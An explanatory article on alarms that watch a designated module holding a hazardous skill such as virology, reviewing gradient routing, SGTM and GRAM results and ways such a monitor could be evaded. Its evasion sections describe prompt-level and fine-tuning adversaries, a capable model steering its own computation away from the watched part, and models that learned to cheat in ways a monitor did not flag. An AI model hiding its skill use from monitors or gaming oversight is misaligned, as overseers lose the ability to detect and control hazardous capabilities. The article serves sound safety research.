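# Can a Model Use a Dangerous Skill While the Module Built to Hold It Stays Quiet?

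## What a localized-capability tripwire is

A localized-capability tripwire is a proposed alarm that monitors the part of an AI model holding a hazardous skill. Some training methods confine one such skill, such as advanced virology, to a known part of the neural network. Software could then watch that part while the model runs and alert someone when its activity passes a set level. The signal would come from inside the model, so it would not depend on how innocent a request looks or on what the model writes about its own reasoning. However, a model might be able to use the skill while the watched part's activity stays below that level. No published study appears to have tested such an alarm against an adversary who knows about it, so any judgement of it rests largely on experiments run for other purposes.

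### Inside a language model

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this with a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. The weights are the stored numbers used in those calculations. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one user to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular run, and they change with every token.

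Most language models follow a design called the Transformer, which arranges the arithmetic in layers. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons. For each token the model keeps one running list of numbers, a vector, which passes through all the layers. A layer adds to this vector and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers call it the residual stream. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

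hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is whatever that layer computes. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of what every layer contributed.

Each component's contribution to that sum is a separate term, which software can measure or delete. The later layers, however, receive only the total, so they would respond in the same way if some other component added the same numbers. Much of the argument about tripwires depends on how likely that is.

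Weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. After each prediction, the training software computes a loss, which is larger the worse the prediction was. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. The software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a much smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, and the software adjusts the weights to make those that earned a high reward more likely.

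### The module, the alarm and the probe

Suppose a general assistant drafts letters, fixes code and answers school biology questions, but also knows advanced virology. Its developer wants a vetted vaccine laboratory to be able to use the virology knowledge, and wants a warning when anyone else uses it. During training, the developer therefore assigns virology to a designated module, a set of neurons, attention heads or added weights for that field alone.

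Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) built a small version of this in *Gradient Routing*. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and masked the gradients for those tokens so that a model with 0.7 billion weights would learn from them mainly in 80 neurons in each of its first eight layers. In a talk about the same work, also titled *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) explained that the developer lets the model learn the skill and controls where in the network it does so.

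A later design adds separate blocks. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, place several small MLPs beside the main MLP of each layer, one for each hazardous field. The combined output is

output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

where h is the incoming vector, E₁ is the main MLP, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0. Setting the virology module's m to 0 is ablation: it switches the module off and leaves an ablated model, the same network without that part. If the ablated model is poor at virology, confinement is good, meaning that the skill depends on the module and is absent elsewhere.

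To use the module as an alarm, the developer leaves it on and computes the module activity during each run, a number meant to show how much the assistant is using the module. The tripwire is the rule that raises an alarm when this number crosses a threshold. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 6. A request for expert help with a dangerous virus might score 8 and set off the alarm, while a request to tidy a spreadsheet might score 0.4 and a school question about vaccines 3, both too low to trigger it.

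Real scores for hazardous and harmless runs would overlap, so any threshold produces two kinds of error. A missed detection, called a silent run from here on, is a run in which the assistant uses the hazardous skill and no alarm sounds. A false alarm is an alarm on a run that doesn't use the skill. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 runs use the hazardous skill. With the threshold at 6, the tripwire catches 45 of them and misses 5, a miss rate of 10 per cent. It also goes off on 100 harmless runs, so fewer than a third of the 145 alarms staff must read are real. Raising the threshold to 8 cuts false alarms to 10 but increases misses to 20.

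Such figures apply only to the requests in the test. If 5 of 50 hazardous requests happen to go undetected, a person who learns what those five have in common can send more like them, and the miss rate for that person may approach 100 per cent. Security researchers therefore want adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how the defence works and tries to defeat it.

A second complication is that a tripwire detects legitimate use of a skill as well as dangerous use, and no threshold separates the two. The vaccine laboratory uses advanced virology every day, so a tripwire that works perfectly will go off each time. Someone still has to decide what an alarm means for a given user.

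The obvious alternative to measuring module activity is a linear probe. It takes activations from the network, commonly from the residual stream, multiplies each by a fixed number and adds up the results. If three activations are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, and the probe's multipliers are 1, 2 and −1, the score is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.4 = 3.6. Researchers fit the multipliers on labelled examples, such as runs a person has marked as misuse or harmless, so that the score predicts the label. The tripwire then compares the score with a threshold, as it would any other signal, and can make the same two kinds of error.

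A developer can fit a probe to an existing model in its ordinary state, whereas a designated module has to be built in during training. The probe can also target a property such as misuse, which is closer to what the developer cares about than use of a skill. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, count the need for labelled examples against probes. That is fair, but the module also needs labels, and it needs them much earlier, on the training text. The module's advantage is that there is a reason to expect a signal from it. If training has put the skill in one place, using the skill should activate that place. Fitting a probe identifies a pattern that accompanied misuse in the examples, but it doesn't ensure that all misuse will produce that pattern.

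### Where the proposal came from

Cloud and colleagues made the suggestion in two short passages in October 2024. The first is in their discussion of entanglement, the overlap between the computation needed for harmful tasks and for harmless ones. Much of what a person must know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a developer who filters out every relevant text may end up with a model that is useless to biologists. The developer could instead confine a narrower skill to a module and delete it. Or, they wrote, the developer could use the method "to robustly detect when a given capability is being used by the model", treating strong activity in the module as the sign. In the second passage, in Appendix L under the heading of access control, they suggested that overseers could watch modules with known functions and limit who may use a sensitive skill. In a forum post, also titled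 *Gradient Routing*, the team again listed monitoring alongside removal as a possible use.

They proposed this but did not test it. In their experiments, they measured whether half of an image encoding could reproduce half of the digits, how much worse language models predicted certain stories or virology papers after ablation, and whether a simulated agent would walk to the right square of a grid. They did not set a threshold on module activity and count what it missed. Good results after ablation are encouraging for an alarm, since a skill that disappears with its module must have depended on it. But those results come from models without the module, and an alarm has to work while the module is present and the rest of the network can also contribute to the skill.

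Later research mostly focused on removal. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda that two members of the team published in 2025, describes disabling modules so that, for example, only trusted scientists have access to advanced virology. It lists what kinds of monitoring such schemes might allow as an open question. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) moves knowledge into designated weights in order to remove it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly localizes cheating on training tasks, then deletes that part of the model.

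The modular pretraining of Roland and colleagues, a project of the firm AE Studio with the AI company Anthropic, is the most developed case, and it has no alarm either. The operator decides in advance which modules a customer gets, and four modules give 16 possible configurations. Many networks contain a router, a learned component that chooses which blocks process each token, and its choices are a signal of a sort. This design has no learned router. A virology module that the operator has switched on helps process every token, even in a request about spreadsheets, so the fact that it is on carries no information about the request. A tripwire would need to measure how much the module contributes. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to production models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company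 is not sure it ever will.

The fullest proposal for watching modules came from Watts and Sokol, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, in November 2026. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Watts and Sokol were motivated by the decline of this safeguard, and they point to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a model that can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. They would build a network whose router sends tokens to labelled modules, and a monitor would see which modules the router chose. Heavy use of the virology module would call for scrutiny, and virology together with deception or long-term planning would call for more. The paper contains a design and five proposed experiments, none of which they had run. The first would test whether module activity reveals the use of a skill when the model writes out no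 reasoning.

Something close to this has been measured, though in models without a designated module. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied four ordinary mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks called experts, and the experts specialize without anyone assigning them a field. The study recorded how much work each expert did while the model read a prompt, and trained a linear detector on the pattern. The detector scored above 0.91 on kinds of harmful request absent from its training examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The division of labour among experts therefore carries information about harmful requests. This doesn't show that one assigned module would carry enough of that information, or that the information would survive someone's effort to hide it.

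### Who could cause a silent run

Four sources of evasion come up in this literature, and they differ in what they can change. A linear probe is also exposed to all four.

A user can change only the input. Lv and colleagues call such people prompt-level adversaries. They write the prompts and see the responses, but have no access to the weights or the measurements. In the running example, a prompt-level adversary looks for a request that still gets expert virology out of the assistant while module activity stays under the threshold. The network is exactly as the developer left it, so whatever confinement the training achieved is still in place.

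Someone with fine-tuning access can change the weights. The relevant case is a customer who fine-tunes the assistant through a service while the developer still runs it, because someone with a private copy of the weights can run them without the alarm. New training might build virology skill in parts of the network that no one is watching. Roland and colleagues tested a limited adversary of this kind, who fine-tunes on 512 text sequences (about half a million tokens) to restore a skill after ablation. They expect a larger effort would partly succeed even against a model that had never seen the hazardous text.

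The developer's own training also changes the weights, without anyone intending harm. To become an assistant, a pretrained model still has to go through instruction fine-tuning and usually reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues list instruction fine-tuning as an unsolved problem for their modular models, and Watts and Sokol worry that reinforcement learning could push skills out of their compartments. Watts and Sokol also warn developers never to penalize a model based on the monitor's readings, because this may remove the signal and leave the behaviour. Ward and colleagues saw a similar effect with a monitor of outputs. When they penalized the cheating it flagged, their models learned to cheat in ways it did not flag.

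Last, a capable model might influence its own computation, even though its weights and the user's request are fixed on a given run. For example, it might work through a problem in a way that makes less use of the watched part. To do this, it would need some control over its activations and some reason to use that control. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) claims in its title that models have such control. Watts and Sokol conjecture that a model trained for compartments would find it very hard to hide which broad skills it is using. This is one of the main things a test would have to settle.

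These sources can also combine. A customer may fine-tune the assistant and then choose prompts to suit the altered weights, and a developer's careless penalty may teach the model to keep a signal low. An alarm that has held up against prompts alone has therefore been tested against only the weakest of these sources.

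## How training confines a skill to a module, and how much escapes

In a silent run, the virology skill has to come from outside the virology module, or from a module that is barely active. So the first thing to establish about a confined model is how much of the skill the rest of the network holds, which is also what has been measured best. Researchers have developed three main confinement methods since 2024, and tested each by ablating the module and measuring what the remaining network could still do.

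### Gradient routing

Training software computes gradients by backpropagation. It starts from the loss and works backwards, and for each component it adds up the effects of that component's output on everything that uses it. In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues multiply each of these effects by a weight that depends on the text. Let Gᵢ(v) be the resulting derivative of the loss on text i with respect to the output of component v. Then

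Gᵢ(v) = Σᵤ αᵢ(v,u) · Gᵢ(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every component u that uses v's output directly, and ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v does. For the loss, G is 1. The developer chooses the α's. If they are all 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 stops any learning signal from passing back along that connection.

Suppose a neuron feeds two later components, and its effects on the loss through them are 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and −0.3 × 1 = −0.3. The ordinary derivative is their sum, 0.7, so training adjusts the weights that feed the neuron. If the text is about virology and the neuron is outside the virology module, the developer sets both α's to 0, which makes the derivative 0 and leaves those weights unchanged. A neuron inside the module keeps α's of 1, so training adjusts the weights that feed it as usual.

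In code, the method needs one extra line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `mask` holds a 1 for each neuron that may learn from this text and a 0 for each that may not. The `detach()` function returns the same number but makes the software treat it as a constant. If a neuron's output is 3 and its mask is 0, the line gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the prediction doesn't change, but no gradient flows back through the neuron. The mask affects only what the network learns, so every neuron, inside or outside the module, still contributes to every prediction.

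The virology experiment described earlier, with 20 chosen tokens and 80 neurons in each of eight layers, gave mixed results. Cloud and colleagues tested the model on general web text and on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. They ablated those neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two WMDP passages. The last column gives the lowest virology loss during that retraining.

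| Test text | Original loss | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 chosen tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.596 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7.5 per cent, and 4.283 to about 1.4 per cent. So ablation did a lot of damage to virology, but slightly more to general text. Virology was worse off than general text only after the repair, when its loss was still 0.182 higher than at the start and general text was almost back to normal.

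Cloud and colleagues read the final column as evidence of successful localization, which is reasonable if the goal is removal. The second row supports them, because the loss also rose on tokens they had not routed. The middle column matters more for an alarm, because it shows that the 80 neurons also contributed to ordinary text in the unrepaired network. Some of the damage may have occurred because later layers had never run without those neurons, which would explain why 32 steps could undo most of it. Either way, the model relied on the neurons' output when the subject was not virology, so a tripwire that measured their activity would probably have gone off on harmless requests.

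### Absorption

Nobody can label every virology passage in a training set of billions of tokens. With gradient routing, confinement does not fail as soon as some labels are missing, as it would if the unlabelled passages trained the whole network. Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as the explanation.

The labelled passages first create useful virology features in the module. The module is also switched on for unlabelled passages, where those features help with prediction. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training does less to build the same features there. Gradients from the unlabelled passages also reach the module and may improve it further.

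In one experiment, the team trained a model with 303 million weights, routing a single token, " California", to one entry of the residual stream. They then looked for the tokens most closely aligned with that entry. "California" came first, as intended. Because of absorption, the related tokens Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Sacramento and Los (as in Los Angeles) also ranked near the top, though the team had not routed them.

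All this requires the module to take part in the forward pass, the calculation that produces the prediction. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with DEMix, an older design that gives each field its own block and runs only one block per layer at a time. They trained small models on children's stories and treated stories that mention trees or forests as the target. When some of these stories had no label, DEMix sent them to the block for ordinary stories, so the tree block did not contribute to the predictions. The ordinary block therefore learned about trees too, and it had far more data, so deleting the tree block improved the model's predictions of tree stories. With gradient routing, deleting the tree block made those predictions worse, and by more than filtering did, in which the developer discards the labelled stories and trains on the rest.

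This could be a problem for the network that Watts and Sokol propose. If its router doesn't select the virology module for an unlabelled virology passage, the module can't absorb anything from that passage.

Absorption also makes monitoring harder. A module that absorbs Oregon along with California is likely to absorb ordinary biology along with advanced virology. That would improve confinement, but it would also raise the module's activity on the school question about vaccines.

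### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduced a stricter version, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in December 2025. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then sets to zero those belonging to weights outside the module. The original method instead blocks the gradient at a neuron's output. This stops earlier weights from learning through that neuron, including the module's own weights in earlier layers, while the weights that carry the neuron's output to the residual stream still learn from the target text.

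The second change concerns harmless text. For passages that a classifier confidently labels as harmless, SGTM sets the module to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network has to manage without it. The treatment of each passage depends on its label:

| Training text | Module during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target field | On | Module only |
| Unlabelled | On | Module and the rest |
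| Labelled as harmless | Set to zero | The rest only |

In the main experiments, the researchers put 75 to 90 per cent of the harmless text in the unlabelled group (the middle row), so the module was on for most of the harmless text.

Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. The model had 64 million weights, and the module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. To look for absorption, they fed the trained model new stories without masking and measured the gradients. The gradients from Spanish stories fell mainly on the module, where they were much larger than those from English stories. In the rest of the network, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, and leave that question to later work.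 The result is therefore stronger evidence for the first half of the absorption account, that the module attracts related text, than for the second half, that the rest of the network learns little from it.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage tests that second half more directly. It asks how much target knowledge from unlabelled text ended up outside the module, and expresses the answer in tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* first trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave a curve from the number of Spanish tokens in training to the loss on Spanish. The researchers then took an SGTM model with its module ablated, measured its loss on Spanish, and read off how many tokens an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model had seen:

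leakage = equivalent tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled target tokens

In the paper's example, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. The ablated model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage is 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the whole network trains normally on every target passage that the filter misses.

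In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The team also tested smaller models, down to 8 million weights, and the larger model leaked less at every level of labelling. This is encouraging, but the range of model sizes is narrow, and other things changed along with size. The larger models were trained on more text, and the module was a smaller share of the network because its number of neurons and heads stayed the same.

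Low leakage also doesn't guarantee that little knowledge has escaped. If a developer's training data contained a billion unlabelled virology tokens, a leakage of 0.007 would mean the rest of the network learned as much virology as it would from training on 7 million. Whether that is enough for dangerous skill depends on how quickly the model learns, and large models learn a great deal from few examples, a point *Beyond Data Filtering* itself raises against filtering. Spanish is also easy to separate because it has its own vocabulary, whereas advanced virology shares most of its words and much of its reasoning with ordinary biology.

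The second test came closer to that problem. The team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target and labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They converted each loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it. After ablation, the model was as good at biology as an ordinary model after 1 per cent of its training. A model trained without the biology articles reached 5 per cent. But by the same measure, ablation also set the model back 38 per cent on medicine, chemistry and earth science, compared with 7 per cent for filtering. The module had apparently learned much of these neighbouring fields, or at least had kept the rest of the network from learning them.

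The most awkward result for a tripwire is in an appendix. Even with its module on, the model was no better at biology than an ordinary model after 15 per cent of its training. The masking had stopped most of the network from learning from biology articles, and the small module could not make up for this. A developer who wants to sell virology help to a vaccine laboratory could not use such a model. The researchers then loosened the masking, so that biology text could also update the token vectors and some of the shared output weights, and made the module four times as wide. With the module on, the model now matched an ordinary one after 70 per cent of its training, and with the module off, one after 12 per cent. The new model is a much better product, but more biology knowledge is now stored outside the module.

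### Separate modules for each field

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a modular pretraining method that lets the developer adjust this compromise. The method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small MLPs to each layer. These MLPs confine a skill only because of how training treats each batch of text.

For a batch of virology papers, the main network and the virology module are on and the other modules are off. The virology module always learns from the batch, but the main network learns from it only some of the time, with a probability the researchers call auxiliary spread. For a batch of general text, the main network always learns. One randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on and learns too, with a probability called core robustness. This trains the main network to work with or without a module.

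In their experiments on real hazardous fields, auxiliary spread was 0.5, so about half of the labelled virology batches taught the main network as well as the module. The ablated models still came close to models that had never seen the text. In a series of small models that Roland and colleagues trained on children's stories, performance was better at the highest auxiliary spread than at the lowest, both on a topic whose module was on and on topics whose modules were off. They report a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss, so 1 means as good as the ordinary model. With auxiliary spread at 0, the ratio was 0.88 with the topic's module on and 0.69 with it off. At 1, where the main network learned from everything, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89.

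Setting core robustness above 0 trains the modules on ordinary text, which matters for monitoring. When it was 0, the modules never trained on general text, but switching one on still produced output that interfered, lowering the compute ratio on general text from 0.98 to 0.87. When it was 1, the main network came to rely on having a module present, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off. Intermediate values avoided both problems. At the 0.2 used for the hazardous fields, each of the four modules would have been on for about 5 per cent of the general batches, or roughly 800 million of the 16 billion general tokens, compared with about 120 million tokens of virology, counting repeats. Nothing in this training pushes a module's activity on ordinary text towards zero, so the developer would have to check how active it is when someone asks about spreadsheets, for example.

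In the smallest model, which had 26 million weights and learned 48 story topics, four of them in modules, turning a module off removed its topic about as well as filtering did. The average compute ratio was 0.95 on topics with their module on, which is nearly as good as ordinary training, and 0.77 on those with it off, compared with 0.78 for filtering. The ratios for removal and filtering are not lower because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is general knowledge of children's stories, which no method of confinement removes. In a sample story that opens with a strange whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

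The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each field supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Roland and colleagues found that one GRAM model closely matched five separately filtered models on both the fields it was meant to keep and those it was meant to lose. They also multiplied a single module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Skill in that field rose steadily with the multiplier, while performance on general text didn't change. So the size of the module's contribution is connected to the skill, at least when someone adjusts it from outside.

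A simpler method did about as well here. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then taught each hazardous field to a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the existing layers. With accurate labels, the frozen part can't learn virology from virology papers, so by construction this method confines the skill as well as filtering does. But that depends on the labels. In models with 400 million weights, the team removed the labels from half of the training data. The LoRA method and filtering both treated the unlabelled virology as general text, and each scored 0.85 on the fields it was supposed to lose. GRAM kept all its modules on for the unlabelled text and let everything learn from it, and after ablation it scored 0.60 on those fields. Its general performance was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering.

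This is the best evidence for absorption on realistic data, but the labels were missing at random. A real classifier would more often miss unusual passages, such as a lab notebook or a forum post written in slang, and these may be least like what the module has already learned. Roland and colleagues call errors of this kind an open question.

The team also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the ablated models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed fields as size increased. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which the ablated model also has, while a larger share of what big models learn is specific to the field. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on, which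 the researchers attribute to a change in how they accumulated gradients.

These comparisons are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that, in absolute terms, the bigger models are still better at the removed skills. A user who wants virology help without activating the module only needs the rest of the network to be good enough to be useful, even if it lags far behind a complete model. This is more likely in larger models.

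### Experts that nobody assigned

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, looked for ready-made modules in an existing mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 8x7B, and found that harmful and harmless prompts mostly share the same experts. The model has 32 layers of eight experts each and sends every token to two experts per layer. Siddiky compared how often the router chose each of the 256 experts on the two kinds of prompt. For 216 experts the difference was below his threshold, so he classed them as shared. Only 18 clearly favoured the harmful prompts, and 22 clearly favoured the harmless ones. With a second measure, based on how sensitive the loss was to the router's weights, he classed 245 as shared.

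This is weak evidence on its own. Siddiky used ten prompts of each kind, chose the thresholds by eye, and did the work for a university course. But his result agrees with an earlier finding he cites from Mixtral's developers, that routing depends more on grammar than on subject. It is also compatible with the results of RouteScan, a detector by Lv and colleagues that identified harmful requests quite well from the load on all the experts. Many slight differences in load can add up to a usable signal even if the skill isn't confined to any single expert. But a detector would have to learn that signal, much as a probe does, and would lack the known location that a designated module provides.

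### What the tests leave out

The largest model trained to confine a skill to a module in these experiments has 5 billion weights, and the largest trained with SGTM has 254 million. Leading commercial models are far larger. Most of the experiments confined a harmless stand-in, such as Spanish or stories about aliens, rather than a dangerous skill, and even the virology text consisted of ordinary published papers.

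All three teams measured removal in language models mainly by loss, which shows how well a model predicts text in a field, not how well it can help someone carry out a procedure. Roland and colleagues point out that loss usually tracks such abilities, but the models in *Beyond Data Filtering* were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. Average loss can also mislead, since a few very bad predictions could raise it while most of the knowledge survived. *Beyond Data Filtering* checked for this and found that loss had risen across biology tokens generally. In sample sentences from the GRAM models, loss rose on technical words such as "latency" and "fission", but hardly at all on grammar. So the loss figures do seem to reflect missing knowledge of the field, but they don't measure how much practical help the rest of the network could still give.

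These teams also did not train a confined language model to be an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this further training could either reinforce the separation or erode it. If the developer leaves the module on while the assistant practises answering biology questions, absorption might continue to draw what the model learns about biology into the module. But fine-tuning could equally teach the main network to answer some of those questions itself, and the confinement measured at the end of pretraining would then no longer hold for the model that customers use.

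## What it means for a module to be active or quiet

Cloud and colleagues suggested that a skill is in use when its module "strongly activates", but they did not define strong activation. There are at least four ways to measure it, and a module may count as quiet by one measure and active by another during the same run.

### Four measures

Take a module that is a small MLP. At each token it receives the vector h from the residual stream and computes

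a = ReLU(U h)

c = g · V a

where U holds the module's incoming weights and V its outgoing weights. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The list a therefore contains the activations of the module's neurons. The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the module's output, and c is the vector that the module adds to the residual stream. The four measures are:

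- Activation size: the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- Gate weight: the value of g.
- Contribution: the length of c.
- Ablation effect: ln p(on) − ln p(off), where p is the probability of the token the model actually wrote, with the module on and then off. This is how much the loss on that token rises after ablation.

A module usually has parts in several layers, so for the first three measures the developer also has to combine the values from each layer, for instance by adding them. Ablation doesn't need this step because it switches off the whole module at once.

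A toy model shows how much the measures can differ. It has three modules of one neuron each and a residual stream with two entries. The probability that it writes a certain technical token is 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), where r is the first entry. The second entry does not affect the prediction. The rest of the network adds −2 to r.

| Module | Activation size | Gate weight | Outgoing weights | Vector added | Contribution | Probability after ablation | Ablation effect |
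|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | (40, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 12% | 2 |
| B | 50 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 10) | 10 | 88% | 0 |

With all three modules on, r is −2 + 4 = 2 and the technical token has a probability of 88 per cent. Module A has the smallest activation and the lowest gate weight, but the prediction depends on it entirely. Module B's activation is 100 times larger than A's but has no effect, because B's outgoing weights are 0. Module C makes the largest contribution, but to an entry that doesn't affect the prediction. An alarm that went off at an activation size of 3 would detect B and C but miss A.

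A real model contained something a little like module C. Cloud and colleagues routed the token " California" to one entry of the residual stream. They then subtracted 30 from that entry partway through the network and had the model write five passages without a prompt. Four mentioned California. The fifth was about the nervous system and the windpipe and named no state. The subtraction may still have shifted the probabilities in that passage, but not enough to change its subject.

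The ablation effect comes closest to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the module made a difference. But it can be almost 0 even when the module took part, if the model didn't need it. The contribution would still show that the module took part. For example, if the rest of the network added 6 to r instead of −2, the technical token would have a probability above 99.9 per cent with module A and 99.8 per cent without it. The ablation effect would be almost 0, but module A's contribution would still be 4.

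Ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the skill, as it may have done in the virology model. But when Cloud and colleagues trained a small story model with 64 extra neurons in each of five layers and no routing, deleting those neurons made a negligible difference. A routed network may react differently. Ablation should be a more reliable measure in SGTM and GRAM, which train the rest of the network to work without the module.

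The ablation effect can also be negative. The GRAM modules that interfered with general text were affecting the model's output, but their average ablation effect on that text was negative.

### Why raw activations mislead

Neurons that behave like Module B are easy to make, even if the module looks contrived. *Not all solutions are created equal*, a 2026 paper on networks that compute the same function, adds neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0. These neurons can be as active as we like without changing the network's output.

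A neuron that does affect the output can also have almost any activation size. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number s and divide its outgoing weights by s, the two changes cancel, because ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z) for any z. With s = 100, module A's activation rises from 0.5 to 50 and its outgoing weight falls from 40 to 0.4. Its contribution is still 0.2 × 50 × 0.4 = 4, but its activation size now equals module B's.

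*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper about choosing which neurons to remove from a network, shows that using a different s for each neuron can put the neurons in any order of activation variance without changing what the network computes. To correct for this, the paper multiplies the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights, so that s cancels. Rescaling doesn't change the contribution either, because s cancels there too.

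The cancellation is exact only for ReLU and similar activation functions. Many language models, including the small story model of Cloud and colleagues, use smoother ones. But in attention heads the cancellation can be exact whatever function the neurons use, because a head applies its value weights and then its output weights with no nonlinear step in between. SGTM's module includes a head in each layer, so the cancellation can be exact there too.

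Raw activation size can be useful within one fixed model. A user can't rescale the weights, and the size may track how much the module is used quite well. But a threshold chosen for one model means nothing in another, and further training could make it meaningless in the same model. Some training also encourages small activations. Cloud and colleagues, for example, added a slight penalty on activation size in their story and virology models. A network can lower such a penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its outgoing weights, without changing how much it uses the module.

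### What each measure costs

Measuring activation size and gate weight takes almost no extra compute, because the model calculates these numbers anyway. Measuring the contribution also takes little. In GRAM, the software calculates each module's output before adding it to the others, so it only has to find the length of one more vector per layer. When the module is a group of neurons inside an ordinary MLP, the software has to calculate their share of the output separately. For the virology model of Cloud and colleagues, with 80 neurons in each of eight layers and 1,536 entries in the residual stream, that takes 80 × 1,536 × 8, or about a million, multiplications per token, compared with roughly 700 million for a full pass through the model's 0.7 billion weights.

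Measuring the ablation effect requires a second forward pass with the module off. This pass takes nearly as much compute as the first because the module is small: in the 800-million-weight models of Roland and colleagues, each module has about 49 million weights. Separate alarms for all four fields would require five passes per token, the normal one plus one for each field. The model also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens as it writes, to avoid recomputing them, and each ablated version would need its own store.

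A developer could wait until the answer is finished and then run the ablated model over the whole text at once, which is faster than doing it token by token, but the alarm would come after the user has the answer. The developer could instead compute the ablation effect only for runs with a high contribution. That would remove many false alarms, but runs with a low contribution would never get the better test. Testing a random 1 per cent of all runs would include some of those and take little compute, but it would miss 99 per cent of the runs that only ablation could reveal.

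### Learning in one place, computing everywhere

Gradient routing controls which parts of the network learn from a text, but not which parts are active when the network processes it. Absorption depends on this, but it is a drawback when the module's activity is used as an alarm, because training a module on virology doesn't train it to stay quiet on other topics.

Their experiment with handwritten digits shows the difference. They trained a network to compress each picture into 32 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. The digits 0 to 4 trained the first half of the numbers, and 5 to 9 trained the second. They then tried to rebuild all the digits from the second half alone. In one version, the errors were 0.09 on the digits 0 to 4 and 0.08 on 5 to 9, so the second half carried nearly as much information about the digits it had never learned from as about those it had.

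To separate the two groups, the researchers had to add penalties to the loss, mainly one on the size of the 32 numbers, which trained directly for quiet activations. With these penalties, the errors were 0.33 and 0.07. The activation penalties in their language models had much smaller coefficients, and the one in the story model had no measurable effect on the loss.

The methods differ in how they treat the module on harmless text:

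| Method | Module during training on harmless text | Training pressure towards silence | Likely activity on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, virology model | On and learning | Very slight activation penalty | High |
| SGTM | Set to zero on confidently labelled text, on and learning elsewhere | None | Probably lower |
| GRAM | Usually off; sometimes one random module is on and learning | None | Unclear, and may depend on the measure |
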